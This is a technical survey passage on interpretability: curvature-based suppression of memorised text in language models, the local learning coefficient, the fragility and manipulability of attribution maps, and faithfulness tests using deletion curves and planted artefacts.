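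$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

The estimated curvature of each component is the product of its two eigenvalues, $\sigma^{\text{grad}}_i\sigma^{\text{act}}_j$. The edit keeps components in descending order of curvature until they account for 60 per cent of the matrix's total curvature, and sets the other coefficients to zero. If one factor has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and the other has 4 and 1, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60 per cent of the total, so the edit would delete the other three components.

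In the 7-billion-parameter model, they edited two of the three matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25. They tested recitation by giving the model the start of a memorised passage and checking whether it reproduced the rest exactly. They used half of the passages from the training data to choose the settings, then tested on the other half and on famous historical quotations, which they had not used for tuning.

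They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns from a list of passages to forget, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which removes the weakest components of a matrix without using curvature. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and method | Training passages recited (%) | Quotations recited (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
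| 7B, original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| 7B, K-FAC edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| 1B, original | 98.5 | 98.5 | 23.2 |
| 1B, K-FAC edit | 2.8 | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2 | 39.6 | 26.9 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0 | 57.0 | 25.4 |

The K-FAC edit clearly generalised better than BalancedSubnet to passages that neither method had seen. The evidence that curvature itself matters is weaker, because SVD did almost as well on the 7B model and had slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest components of a matrix may happen to align with its high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly. The K-FAC edit had a clearer advantage over SVD on the smaller model, though its perplexity there was worse than BalancedSubnet's.

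Merullo and colleagues found stronger evidence in an image classifier. They trained it with random labels on 10 per cent of the images, and it could learn these labels only by memorising them. After the edit, the share of these images that the network gave their memorised label fell from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and the share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. SVD removed just as much memorisation, but the network then labelled only 58.9 per cent of the mislabelled images correctly, and its accuracy on new images rose only to 67.8 per cent.

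### Arithmetic, facts and reasoning after the edit

Merullo and colleagues then tested the edited 7B model on other tasks. The table gives a selection of the scores, in per cent.

| Task | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |
| Trivia with a source text (TriviaQA) | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
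| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

They summarise the results as a spectrum. Scores on logical reasoning were 95 to 106 per cent of the original, compared with 93 to 99 per cent for questions with a source text, 74 to 86 per cent for facts from memory, 66 to 74 per cent for mathematics, and 3 to 16 per cent for recitation. These ranges leave out some tests, including multistep arithmetic, which kept 40 per cent of its original score. The improvement on Boolean expressions amounts to 12 questions out of 250.

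In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also damaged the model's recall of less common facts more than its recall of common ones. Accuracy on the most frequent kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, but accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78 per cent of its original value.

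This pattern fits the averaging argument, since a rare fact affects the loss on few examples. But it also means that low curvature marks whatever is rarely needed to predict the sampled text, whether or not the model memorised it. Merullo and colleagues concede that arithmetic may rely on precise, specialised computation instead of memorised sums. Sampling text with more arithmetic would presumably raise the curvature of the directions used for arithmetic.

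The edit suppresses recitation but may not erase the memorised text. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the starting point of the prompts, the edited model recited an average of 13.3 tokens, up from 6.6. They expect memorised text could return after further training. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from their employer, Goodfire, also calls the method immature and sometimes heavy-handed.

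Rescaling a whole layer does not affect the edit, because it multiplies every curvature in a matrix by the same factor. But in these models, multiplying a single hidden unit's weights in one of the edited matrices by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the output unchanged. This would change the curvatures in that matrix unevenly, so the edit might remove different components even though the model computes the same function.

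*K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a Hugging Face project, provides code for reproducing the experiment on the 1B model. It lists expected figures taken from the original paper, so they don't confirm the result. It also proposes ranking components by curvature times the squared coefficient $C_{ij}^2$, which is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency without the factor of ½. This ranking can differ sharply from the original paper's. A component with curvature 0.01 and coefficient 10 has a saliency of 0.5, while one with curvature 1 and coefficient 0.1 has a saliency of 0.005. The original rule would still delete the first component before the second because its curvature is lower.

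*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) add new information to a model by changing its weights only along low-curvature K-FAC directions, so that the edit disturbs the model's other behaviour as little as possible. The results for arithmetic and rare facts suggest that such edits could overwrite abilities that are seldom needed for the text used to estimate the curvature.

### Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

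Flat directions also cause errors in the formulas. Hassibi and Stork note that the Hessian is normally degenerate before pruning, so they use damping of between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$. In the product model at $a = b = 1$, with damping of $10^{-4}$, Optimal Brain Surgeon gives $a$ a saliency of only 0.0001, because its update raises $b$ to about 2 to compensate for removing $a$. But with $a = 0$ the output is zero whatever $b$ is, so the loss actually rises by 0.5. The estimate is wrong because it follows the flat direction at $(1, 1)$ in a straight line to $a = 0$, while the weights that fit the data lie on the curve $ab = 1$, which never reaches $a = 0$.

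Moving the weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero can still change the loss. For example, the losses $w^4$ and $0$ both have zero curvature at $w = 0$, but $w^4$ increases as $w$ moves away from 0. When several directions share the same eigenvalue, the individual eigenvectors are also arbitrary, because any rotation of them works equally well. Networks tend to have many eigenvalues at or near zero, so a single flat eigenvector may have no meaning of its own.

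Singular learning theory studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted rise in loss, $\varepsilon$, goes to zero. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

For the loss $w^2$, the permitted weights lie between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \frac12$. For $w^4$, $\lambda$ is $\frac14$, and for a completely flat loss it is 0. At a minimum with $d$ weights and an invertible Hessian, $\lambda$ is $d/2$.

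In the product model, the permitted weights near any minimum form a strip along the curve $ab = 1$, with a width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The coefficient $\lambda$ is therefore $\frac12$, the same as for a model with one weight. The strip is narrower at $(10, 0.1)$ than at $(1, 1)$, but rescaling changes only the constant in front of $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. Measuring volume only in a small neighbourhood also avoids the infinite regions that Dinh and colleagues found.

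For a large network, researchers estimate the coefficient by local sampling, as Bayesian influence functions do. They draw weights with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. If the volume grows as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, the average rise in loss across the samples is about $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of $\lambda$.

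*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual convergence guarantees for this sampling may not hold for neural networks, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose $\beta$ or the strength of the penalty that keeps samples near the trained weights. That penalty depends on distance in weight space, so rescaling a network could change the estimate even though the true coefficient stays the same. The coefficient also describes the network as a whole, so in the product model it is $\frac12$, with no part assigned to $a$ or $b$.

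## Instability under small changes, retraining and choice of method

Curvature with respect to the input, not the weights, determines how quickly an attribution changes when the input does. An attribution can also change when someone retrains the network or uses another method. Only some of these changes indicate a faulty method. A gradient that differs sharply between two nearly identical photographs may be correct for both, and two equally accurate networks may depend on different features. But a method is at fault if its scores change while the model's output for every image stays the same.

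### Curvature and small changes to the input

The first-order Taylor expansion of the gradient is

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta,$$

so a small step $\delta$ changes a gradient map by about the input Hessian times the step. The output changes by about $\nabla f^{\top}\delta + \frac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. If the step is at right angles to the gradient, the first of these terms is zero. The second shrinks with the square of the step, while the change in the map shrinks only in proportion to it. With a curvature of 100 in such a direction, a step of 0.01 changes the gradient by 1 but the output by only 0.005.

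In a ReLU network, the Hessian of a logit is zero within each linear region, so a small input change alters the gradient only if it crosses a boundary between regions. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ is an extreme case. Its output is 1 at both $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$, but its gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so all the importance moves from the first feature to the second.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested attribution maps on 512 photographs that an ImageNet classifier labelled correctly. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255. The predicted label stayed the same, but on average the old and new maps shared less than 30 per cent of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. This held for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The low overlap exaggerates the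 change, because the overall shape of the maps changed little under random noise.

Noise designed to change the map had a far larger effect. Ghorbani and colleagues added such noise to a photograph of a trailer truck, which moved the brightest area of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate, perhaps because it averages gradients along a path.

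Influence functions changed too, because their formula contains the gradient of the loss on the test image. In a task of distinguishing roses from sunflowers, the altered images kept on average only two of their five most influential training images. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the network's confidence in the sunflower label increased. These scores used only the last layer's weights, so the experiment doesn't show how influence scores for a whole network would change.

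Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility partly to the number of input features. Many tiny changes can add up if someone chooses their signs. Suppose $f(x) = g(w^{\top}x)$ for a curved function $g$, where $w$ has length 1 and equal entries. If each of 150,528 inputs changes by 0.01 with the same sign as its weight, $w^{\top}x$ changes by 3.9. With random signs, the typical change is only 0.01. This model cannot show how a map's pattern changes, because its gradient always points along $w$ and every score grows or shrinks by the same factor. For the pattern to change, the network needs at least two units with different weights.

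Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their attribution maps matched a target chosen in advance. They altered a photograph of a dog to produce the map for a cat, and another image to produce a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested 100 images for each of six attribution methods. The network's classification never changed, and its outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

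The six methods included the $z^+$ version of LRP and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation's map had hardly changed in Nie and colleagues' panda experiment, but changes aimed at the map itself did alter it. A method whose map is insensitive to the chosen class can therefore still be easy to manipulate.

The explanation that Dombrowski and colleagues offer is geometric. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns quickly as one moves along it, although the output stays constant. For networks that use softplus with sharpness $\beta$ in place of ReLU, they proved that

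$$\lVert n(p) - n(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\,d(p, p_0).$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between two inputs along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature, and $C$ depends on the weights. Two photographs that are close in a straight line can be far apart along the surface, and the bound then allows very different maps. The bound also grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the surface is a right-angled corner, and the two inputs above lie on either side of it. The theorem covers only gradients, so it doesn't explain why the modified backpropagation methods were vulnerable.

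Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the method, since the gradient correctly measures the sensitivity at both inputs. This is a good defence of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but it does not help a doctor who takes the bright area as the reason for a diagnosis, because a scan that looks the same and gets the same diagnosis could have a different bright area. Researchers have also built models whose explanations conceal the features they use.

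### The constant-shift test

The constant-shift test isolates a fault in the method. It adds a constant vector $c$ to every input and changes the biases of the first layer from $b$ to $b - Wc$. The first layer then computes

$$W(x + c) + (b - Wc) = Wx + b,$$

exactly as before, so every later activation, output and gradient stays the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* proposes that attributions should also stay the same, a requirement it calls input invariance.

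Plain gradients satisfy the requirement, but gradient times input does not, because a shift of $c_i$ in feature $i$ changes its score from $x_i g_i$ to $(x_i + c_i)g_i$, where $g_i$ is the derivative. If $g_i$ is nonzero, the shift $c_i = t_i/g_i - x_i$ produces any desired score $t_i$. This is why gradient times input gave different maps for the two digit networks described earlier.

When Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs, they moved the input to a point where the network had a different gradient. Here the network responds identically to each picture, so the change in the map cannot reflect anything new about the model. The change comes from the implicit baseline of zero, and it disappears if the baseline shifts with the input, as it did for Integrated Gradients.

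### Measuring stability when the prediction stays the same

If a change to a photograph also changes the predicted class, the attribution map should change too. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) therefore scored only pairs of images that the model assigned to the same class. They tested four attribution methods on four image classifiers and about 70,000 images. The changes were a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression.

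The table shows their averages for ImageNet, the dataset the classifiers were trained on. SSIM compares local patterns in the two maps. The last column is the number of entries in both top-100 lists divided by the number in either. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale rank correlations to run from 0 to 1, but the table shows them on the usual scale of −1 to 1.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap |
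|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 |

The ordering of features under Integrated Gradients was mostly lost. Its rescaled score was 0.603, on a scale where 0.5 means no correlation, though Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe the ordering as moderately well preserved. An overlap of 0.060 means that two lists of 100 entries share about 11.

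Grad-CAM was the most stable method on every dataset and classifier tested. The paper attributes this to Grad-CAM's coarse map, often only 7 by 7 cells, which absorbs small changes. It acknowledges that a stable map can still be wrong.

Some of the results need caution. The comparison seems to match pixels at the same position without rotating or shifting the maps back, so a map that correctly followed the object would count as unstable. The published figures for how often the prediction stayed the same are also inconsistent. In one table, a shift never preserves more than 0.6 per cent of predictions in any setting. Even the highest values in that table would average only 41 per cent across the five changes, but a different table gives an average of 63.3 per cent for ImageNet. The ranking of methods is probably more reliable than the comparison between kinds of change, which the paper acknowledges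 is mainly between rotation and noise.

### Retraining the same network

Training usually involves random choices, so repeating it gives a different network. The set of models that perform about equally well on a task is called the Rashomon set. If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, a network that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_2$ are equally accurate. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and each is correct for its own network. One of the impossibility theorems for attribution also starts from correlated features of this kind.

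Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated three sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained 100 networks for each source, varying only that source, and another 100 varying all three. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They compared attributions only where two networks predicted the same class, counting the top-ranked features that the two maps shared.

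On three tabular datasets, networks that differed only in their initial weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. Letting everything vary gave results close to those for initial weights alone, which suggests that initial weights matter most. This pattern held for gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, so it is unlikely to be specific to one method. However, all the networks used to test data order and dropout started from the same set of initial weights, and a different set might have given different results.

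The differences between sources were smaller on two image datasets. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features from any starting point, but they used a different architecture for images, so they cannot separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the data. They also suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images because the top 10 per cent contains more features. This cannot explain higher average overlap, because two random maps have on average a tenth of their top 10 per cent in common, however many features there are.

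On the tabular data, different initial weights often produced a smaller Rashomon set, meaning fewer networks near the best accuracy, but those networks disagreed more in both predictions and attributions. A larger set therefore did not mean more disagreement. Accuracy is also a poor way to judge whether two networks are interchangeable. On CIFAR-10, some networks with nearly equal accuracy disagreed about the class of up to half the test images.

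### Changing the type of model

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared five types of model on 24 tabular datasets. Four types were based on decision trees and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. Thackshanaramana calculated SHAP scores for inputs that all five models labelled the same way, then made 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of comparisons, and at least one of the three most important features differed in 76.8 per cent.

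XGBoost, a tree-based model, and logistic regression both predicted that some defendants were at high risk of reoffending. For these defendants, XGBoost gave most weight to prior convictions, while logistic regression gave most weight to age. A defendant who asked for the main reason for the prediction would get a different answer depending on which model the court used.

A second experiment added neural networks:

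| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Correlation below 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7 |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0 |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4 |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1 |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9 |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8 |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. There is good evidence that model type matters, but the neural networks don't fit the claim well, because the explanations for two of them disagreed almost as often as those for a linear model and a tree. This is consistent with Apicella and colleagues' finding that changing only the initial weights can change the attributions.

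In a control experiment, pairs of XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1, probably because XGBoost makes no random choices in its default settings, so changing the seed had no effect. Thackshanaramana instead takes the result as proof that training randomness explains nothing.

The main study also used different SHAP algorithms for different types of model. It computed exact scores for trees with TreeSHAP and estimated scores for logistic regression with KernelSHAP, and the two algorithms can treat missing features differently. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap in correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, but some of the original gap may have come from comparing two SHAP algorithms.

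Exact SHAP scores depend only on the model's outputs, the data and the way missing features are filled in, so two models with the same numerical output for every input would get the same scores. The models in this study agreed only on the label, and their outputs could otherwise differ. If their scores differ because the models do, that is not an error in SHAP, however large the difference. But it would be a mistake to present one model's attributions as the reason for a real-world decision when those of a similarly accurate model point to a different reason.

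### Disagreement between methods

Methods can also disagree about the same model and input. *The disagreement problem in explainable machine learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) studied this from practitioners' viewpoint. According to Thackshanaramana's summary, LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods gave substantially different attributions for the same trained model, and practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the conflict.

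Different measures can make the same disagreement between methods look mild or serious. Suppose one method gives four features the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 3, 4, 1 and 2. The methods agree on which two features are the most important, disagree on which of those ranks first, and have a rank correlation of 0.6. If the researcher compares absolute values, none of these measures can detect that one method reports a feature as evidence for the class and the other reports it as evidence against.

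Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, compared methods on photographs of everyday objects, using one classifier. They measured overlap by dividing the area that two highlighted regions shared by the total area the two covered together. The overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4, and it was similarly low for other pairs of methods. The exact values depend on where one draws the edge of a highlighted region.

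Agreement between attribution methods can be a sign of stability, but it does not show that the attributions are correct. It is evidence of stability only if the methods could have disagreed. In some networks, gradient times input, basic LRP and DeepLIFT are the same calculation, so their agreement there is guaranteed. Disagreement counts against a method only when both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity. This is true of two SHAP algorithms with the same value function, but not of occlusion and Shapley values.

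### Smoothing, flatter networks and averages

Dombrowski and colleagues propose replacing ReLU with a low-sharpness softplus when computing the map, while leaving the deployed network unchanged. A sharpness of about 1 worked well and restored the original maps of manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, and they proved that the two methods are equivalent for a network with a single unit and suitable noise. Softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each of typically 10 to 50 noisy copies. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead, but this was substantially harder.

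Smoothing makes the map more reliable across neighbouring inputs but less precise about a single input, because the map now describes a different function. If we write $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and replace the max with a softplus of sharpness 10, the gradients at the two neighbouring inputs become $(0.525, 0.475)$ and $(0.475, 0.525)$, which are almost the same. But with a sharpness of 1, the gradient at $(1, 3)$ is $(0.88, 0.12)$, although a small change to $x_2$ has no effect on the original function's output there.

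Another remedy is to train a network with less curvature. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives a bound on the input Hessian from the weights and from the first and second derivatives of the activation function. A smoother softplus lowers the bound, provided the weights do not grow enough to offset this.

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) makes the sharpness of each layer a trainable parameter and penalises high values. Ordinary softplus is awkward in deep networks because it maps zero to a positive number. With a sharpness of 1, applying it $n$ times to zero gives $\log(n + 1)$, which grows without limit. The paper corrects this with a centred softplus.

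Flatter networks address the cause of the instability, since their own behaviour varies less from one input to the next. But they are new models, so their maps cannot explain a network already in use. If the true relation has a sharp threshold, such as a dose above which a drug becomes toxic, a network that cannot bend sharply will predict badly near it. A flat network can also still depend on a different feature after retraining. For example, the linear models $x_1$ and $x_2$ have no curvature but depend on different features.

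To handle disagreement across training runs, Apicella and colleagues suggest averaging attributions over several good models and reporting the spread, such as how often each feature reaches the top ranks. Averaging the attributions of the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which describes neither of them but correctly describes a third model that outputs their average. For gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, and Shapley values, the average of the attributions equals the attribution of the averaged output. Someone who deploys the average of several networks can therefore explain its output faithfully, but must train and run them all. This equality fails if the networks vote on a class, or if the software takes absolute values before averaging.

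Those who deploy only one model can still use other models to detect explanations that may be unreliable. Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlations between the attributions of all pairs of models that agree on an input's label. When this average was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model's explanation agreed in 89.2 per cent of cases, compared with 34.1 per cent when the average was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets used to test them, so they may work less well on other data. A high average also shows only that the models' attributions agree, which could happen because all the models learned the same spurious feature.

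## Tests of faithfulness with deleted and planted features

Several models or methods can agree on an attribution and all be wrong in the same way. A more direct check than agreement is to change the features that an attribution ranks highest and see how the output responds. Researchers can also plant a feature in the training data, so that they know what the network must be using, and then see whether the attributions identify it.

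### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes an input's features one step at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the output after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Researchers usually include a random ranking for comparison.

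Suppose we add a third feature with a weak effect to the running example:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.2x_3.$$

At $(1, 1, 1)$ the output is 1.2. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.2)$ and the occlusion scores are $(0, 0, 0.2)$, so a deletion test removes the features in a different order for each method.

| Ranking | Order of deletion | Start | One deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted |
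|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Occlusion | $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The average height of the curve is 0.67 for Shapley values and 0.87 for occlusion, so Shapley values look more faithful. But after one deletion the output is lower under occlusion, so a researcher who looked only at the start of the curve would choose occlusion. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) criticises deletion tests because, when either of two features is enough to keep the output high, whichever is deleted first looks useless.

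Patch size can reverse the result again, even when the model and the attributions stay the same. Software normally deletes whole patches of an image, not single pixels. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie in the same patch, deleting that patch immediately lowers the output to 0.2, and the Shapley ranking scores better from the first step.

### Retraining after deletion

A deletion curve may also fall because the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to rule this out with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". ROAR computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The altered test images then resemble the ones the new network was trained on. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) report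 that several attribution methods did about as badly in this test as random rankings.

However, as in the retraining test by Shah and colleagues, the new network is not the one the map explains. If two features are always equal and the original network uses only one, the new network can use the other without losing accuracy. ROAR then counts a correct attribution as a failure, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

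The shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. If a map outlines a handwritten 7, blanking those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a 7, and a network can learn to recognise the digit from the hole. ROAD, a later method, replaces each deleted pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours. This hides the hole and keeps the image closer to the training data, so ROAD does not retrain the network. The averaging can also restore information the test was supposed to remove. If three pixels in a row have brightness 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, replacing the middle one with the average of its neighbours gives 0.6 again, apart from the noise.

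### Replacement values and the chosen class

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much these choices matter on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes (no lesion, benign and malignant). The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them through attention. The researchers deleted patches in four ways. Two used extreme black and white values, which lay outside the range of every test scan. The third used the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, kept the network from using the deleted patches, so it needed no replacement value.

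The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of their methods. Lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights across layers using gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradient over positions.

| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
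| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first when patches are replaced with black, and Grad-CAM ranks first when they are replaced with white or the darkest value. Poolpol and colleagues present this as a change in ranking, but the differences are at most 0.01 and the confidence intervals overlap, so the change could be due to chance. Black patches have a much clearer effect on the comparison as a whole. With them, every method does about as well as a random ranking, and HiResCAM slightly worse, so a test with black patches alone would have made all the maps seem useless. With attention masking, however, HiResCAM does much better than random.

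The choice of class made a larger difference. A raw attention map is the same for every class, while Grad-CAM gives a separate map for each. To compare the two kinds fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first to last among the real methods. They conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing the class. This is plausible, but they also replaced ReLU with absolute gradients in the averaged versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the class.

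The study had only 116 test scans, and the network classified 57 per cent of them correctly. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because a map can be faithful to a wrong prediction. However, the methods may rank differently on a more accurate network. Poolpol and colleagues list patch size among the choices that matter, but they didn't vary it.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, propose a different replacement. They first make an adversarial copy of the input, $x^{\text{adv}}$, by changing every feature slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss. They then copy values from it into the features under test:

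$$x' = (1 - M)\odot x + M\odot x^{\text{adv}},$$

where $M$ is 1 for the selected features and 0 for the rest. If a ranking is faithful, replacing the top features should hurt accuracy more than replacing the bottom ones.

They compared this test with zeroing and with an interpolation method based on ROAD, using images, two representations of sound and three of EEG recordings of brain activity. In all six domains, their test rated a different method most faithful than either of the other tests did. For images, it rated a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM highest, while the other two rated Grad-CAM itself highest. Zeroing and interpolation agreed in four of the six domains.

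Hsieh and colleagues give two reasons to trust their version. The first is that random rankings show a smaller gap between the top and bottom features with it. This is weak evidence because the top ten and bottom ten features in a random ranking are both random sets, so the expected gap is zero for any replacement. A gap in practice mainly reflects too few random draws. The second reason is that their version gave the most consistent results between ranking methods by their top features and ranking them by their bottom features in 30 of 48 settings, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeroing. They acknowledge that consistency alone does not show a test is unbiased.

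The three tests probably disagree because they measure different things. The adversarial test makes small changes that raise the loss, so it measures sensitivity. Where the output is saturated, as in the running example at $(1, 1)$, these changes have no effect and all rankings score the same. The methods that scored best on this test for sound and EEG were all plain or smoothed gradients, which also measure sensitivity. Zeroing measures the effect of moving features all the way to a baseline of zero, and a form of Integrated Gradients scored best on it in three of those five domains. The choice of replacement may therefore determine which kind of method scores best.

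### Planting a feature in the training data

Deletion tests have no true attribution to compare with. Zhou and colleagues create one by modifying ordinary datasets. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$, which is 50 per cent when $r = 0.5$. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every image in just one of the two relabelled classes. A network that reaches 95 per cent accuracy must be using the artefact.

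Changing the labels solves a problem in earlier work. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from birds in images whose backgrounds matched the class perfectly. The network was accurate on the backgrounds alone, so they treated the background as the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone, so the background was not the only feature it could have used.

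They also include in the correct area every place where an artefact could appear, because a network can use an artefact's absence to classify an image. If one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom, a network can classify every image from the top edge alone.

For their main experiment they collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species, chosen as four pairs that are easy to confuse. The artefacts were a watermark, blurring, noise, and changes in brightness or hue. They trained 100 networks with $r = 0.5$, of which 70 per cent reached an accuracy above 95 per cent. For these networks they computed the share of the total absolute attribution that fell inside the correct area, which should have been close to 100 per cent.

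None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to a perfect score. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent when the area covered 40 per cent of the image, where a random map would have scored 40 per cent. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a map for an image without the watermark could mislead someone about why the network put that image in the other class.

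The measure is strict. If the artefact covered 10 per cent of an image and every pixel outside it had a tenth of the attribution of a pixel inside, the artefact would stand out clearly on a heat map but have only 53 per cent of the total attribution. For gradients, some of the attribution outside the artefact may also correctly reflect sensitivity, as on BlockMNIST. A low share therefore shows that a map does not divide credit accurately, but a user might still find the artefact with it.

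Zhou and colleagues trained another 100 networks while varying how visible the artefact was, for example by changing the size of the watermark's letters. SHAP gave watermarks a larger share of the attribution as they became more visible, and no other combination of method and artefact showed a consistent trend. This result is more worrying for anyone looking for an artefact they do not already suspect, because people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see, and no method provided it. Even a perfect map would show only which parts of the image the network uses. If a network relies on a slight change of hue across the bird, the map will highlight the bird, and the user will see nothing wrong.

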